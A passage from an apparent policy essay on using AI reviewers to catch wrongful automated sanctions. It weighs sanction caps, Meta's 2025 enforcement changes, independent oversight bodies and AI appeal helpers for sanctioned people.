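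The AI reviewer with the middle threshold from the earlier example would correct 4,000 of the 5,000 wrongful sanctions and drop only 1,900 justified ones. The cap would spare 1,000 more innocent people than that reviewer, but it would also let off 74,100 more violators, or about 74 for each additional person spared. Few people would accept that trade-off when the sanction is hiding a comment. It might be right for fraud findings that can bankrupt a family, and the agency could limit the harm from letting violators off by reviewing the most serious cases first.

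Naito rejects AI review as a solution because an AI that checks another AI must itself be checked. This is true, but people can check the reviewing AI with a blind sample instead of reading every case. The objection is stronger where the law requires a person to vouch for each decision, since that person can't learn from a sample whether the file in front of them is one of the mistakes.

Meta's experience suggests that a milder limit can be much less burdensome. In January 2025, Meta decided to look proactively mainly for illegal and severe violations, and to wait for a user's report before acting on most others. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company also switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, required more confidence before removing a post, and sometimes required several layers of review. Mistakes in the United States fell by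 half within about three months.

Over the same period, bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of content by Meta's measure, and violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributes the first rise to a burst of sharing in March and the second partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Part of the improvement may have come simply from removing fewer posts, which reduces the number of wrongful removals even if Meta's judgement is no better. Still, Meta seems to have been able to drop a lot of enforcement with little harm.

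A strict cap protects the accused better than any other design here, because nobody is sanctioned without a proper review. But it can't supply evidence missing from the file, and it leaves some victims of real violations with nobody to act on their complaints.

### Who should run the AI reviewer?

Most enforcers would expect to run the AI reviewer themselves. They already hold the files and can check a sanction before it takes effect. But they would also set the threshold for reversing a sanction and decide what counts as a mistake, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals shows what can happen when an agency reviews its own decisions. An agency that collects penalties, as Michigan's did, has a further reason to prefer a reviewer that rarely reverses them.

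An independent body, such as an ombudsman or a tribunal, has no such motive. It could run its own AI reviewer, from a different developer, on every sanction or a large random share, and publish the results. Getting access to the records would be difficult, as Appeals Centre Europe found with suspended accounts. Engstrom and Ho have similar doubts about oversight boards for government AI, which would take up scarce expert time and might still know too little about how the tools work in practice. An independent reviewer would therefore need a legal right to the original records. It would also need the power to suspend sanctions, because otherwise a person it found innocent could remain under sanction.

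The sanctioned person could have an AI reviewer too. It would read the decision, find the exception that might apply, ask for the relevant documents and draft the appeal. It has a great advantage over the other two because its user may know the decisive fact and wants to share it. An AI working for the family that never flew would have asked what happened at the airport and could then have requested the hospital letter.

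Free AI help with appeals would also help guilty people. On the imaginary Platform A, 3,000 of the 10,000 wrongly sanctioned users appealed, as did 7,000 of the 990,000 whose sanctions were justified. If AI help raised those shares to 80% and 10%, the platform would receive 107,000 appeals instead of 10,000. Another 5,000 innocent people would have a chance of redress, but only 7.5% of appeals would deserve to succeed, down from 30%. At ten minutes per appeal, reviewing them would take about 2,230 shifts instead of 210. Staff who rejected more than nine in ten appeals might soon start skimming them.

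Charging for appeals would reduce their number but keep out poor people, which is also Naito's objection to fees. It would be fairer to ask for evidence that staff can check quickly, such as a payslip, and to let people without documents explain themselves to a caseworker. Each sanction allows only a limited number of appeals, so the number of sanctions limits the workload.

Engstrom and Ho warn that wealthy parties can learn to fool a government's AI, for example by wording a financial disclosure so that the software rates it as low risk. If only large companies could afford a good AI defender, they would escape justified sanctions while ordinary claimants continued to suffer wrongful ones. A government could fund a defender for everyone and have a legal aid body run it instead of the enforcer, since people will hesitate to tell the truth to software that belongs to their accuser. Even a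 very good defender can only make the argument, so somebody at the agency or the tribunal still needs the power to accept it.
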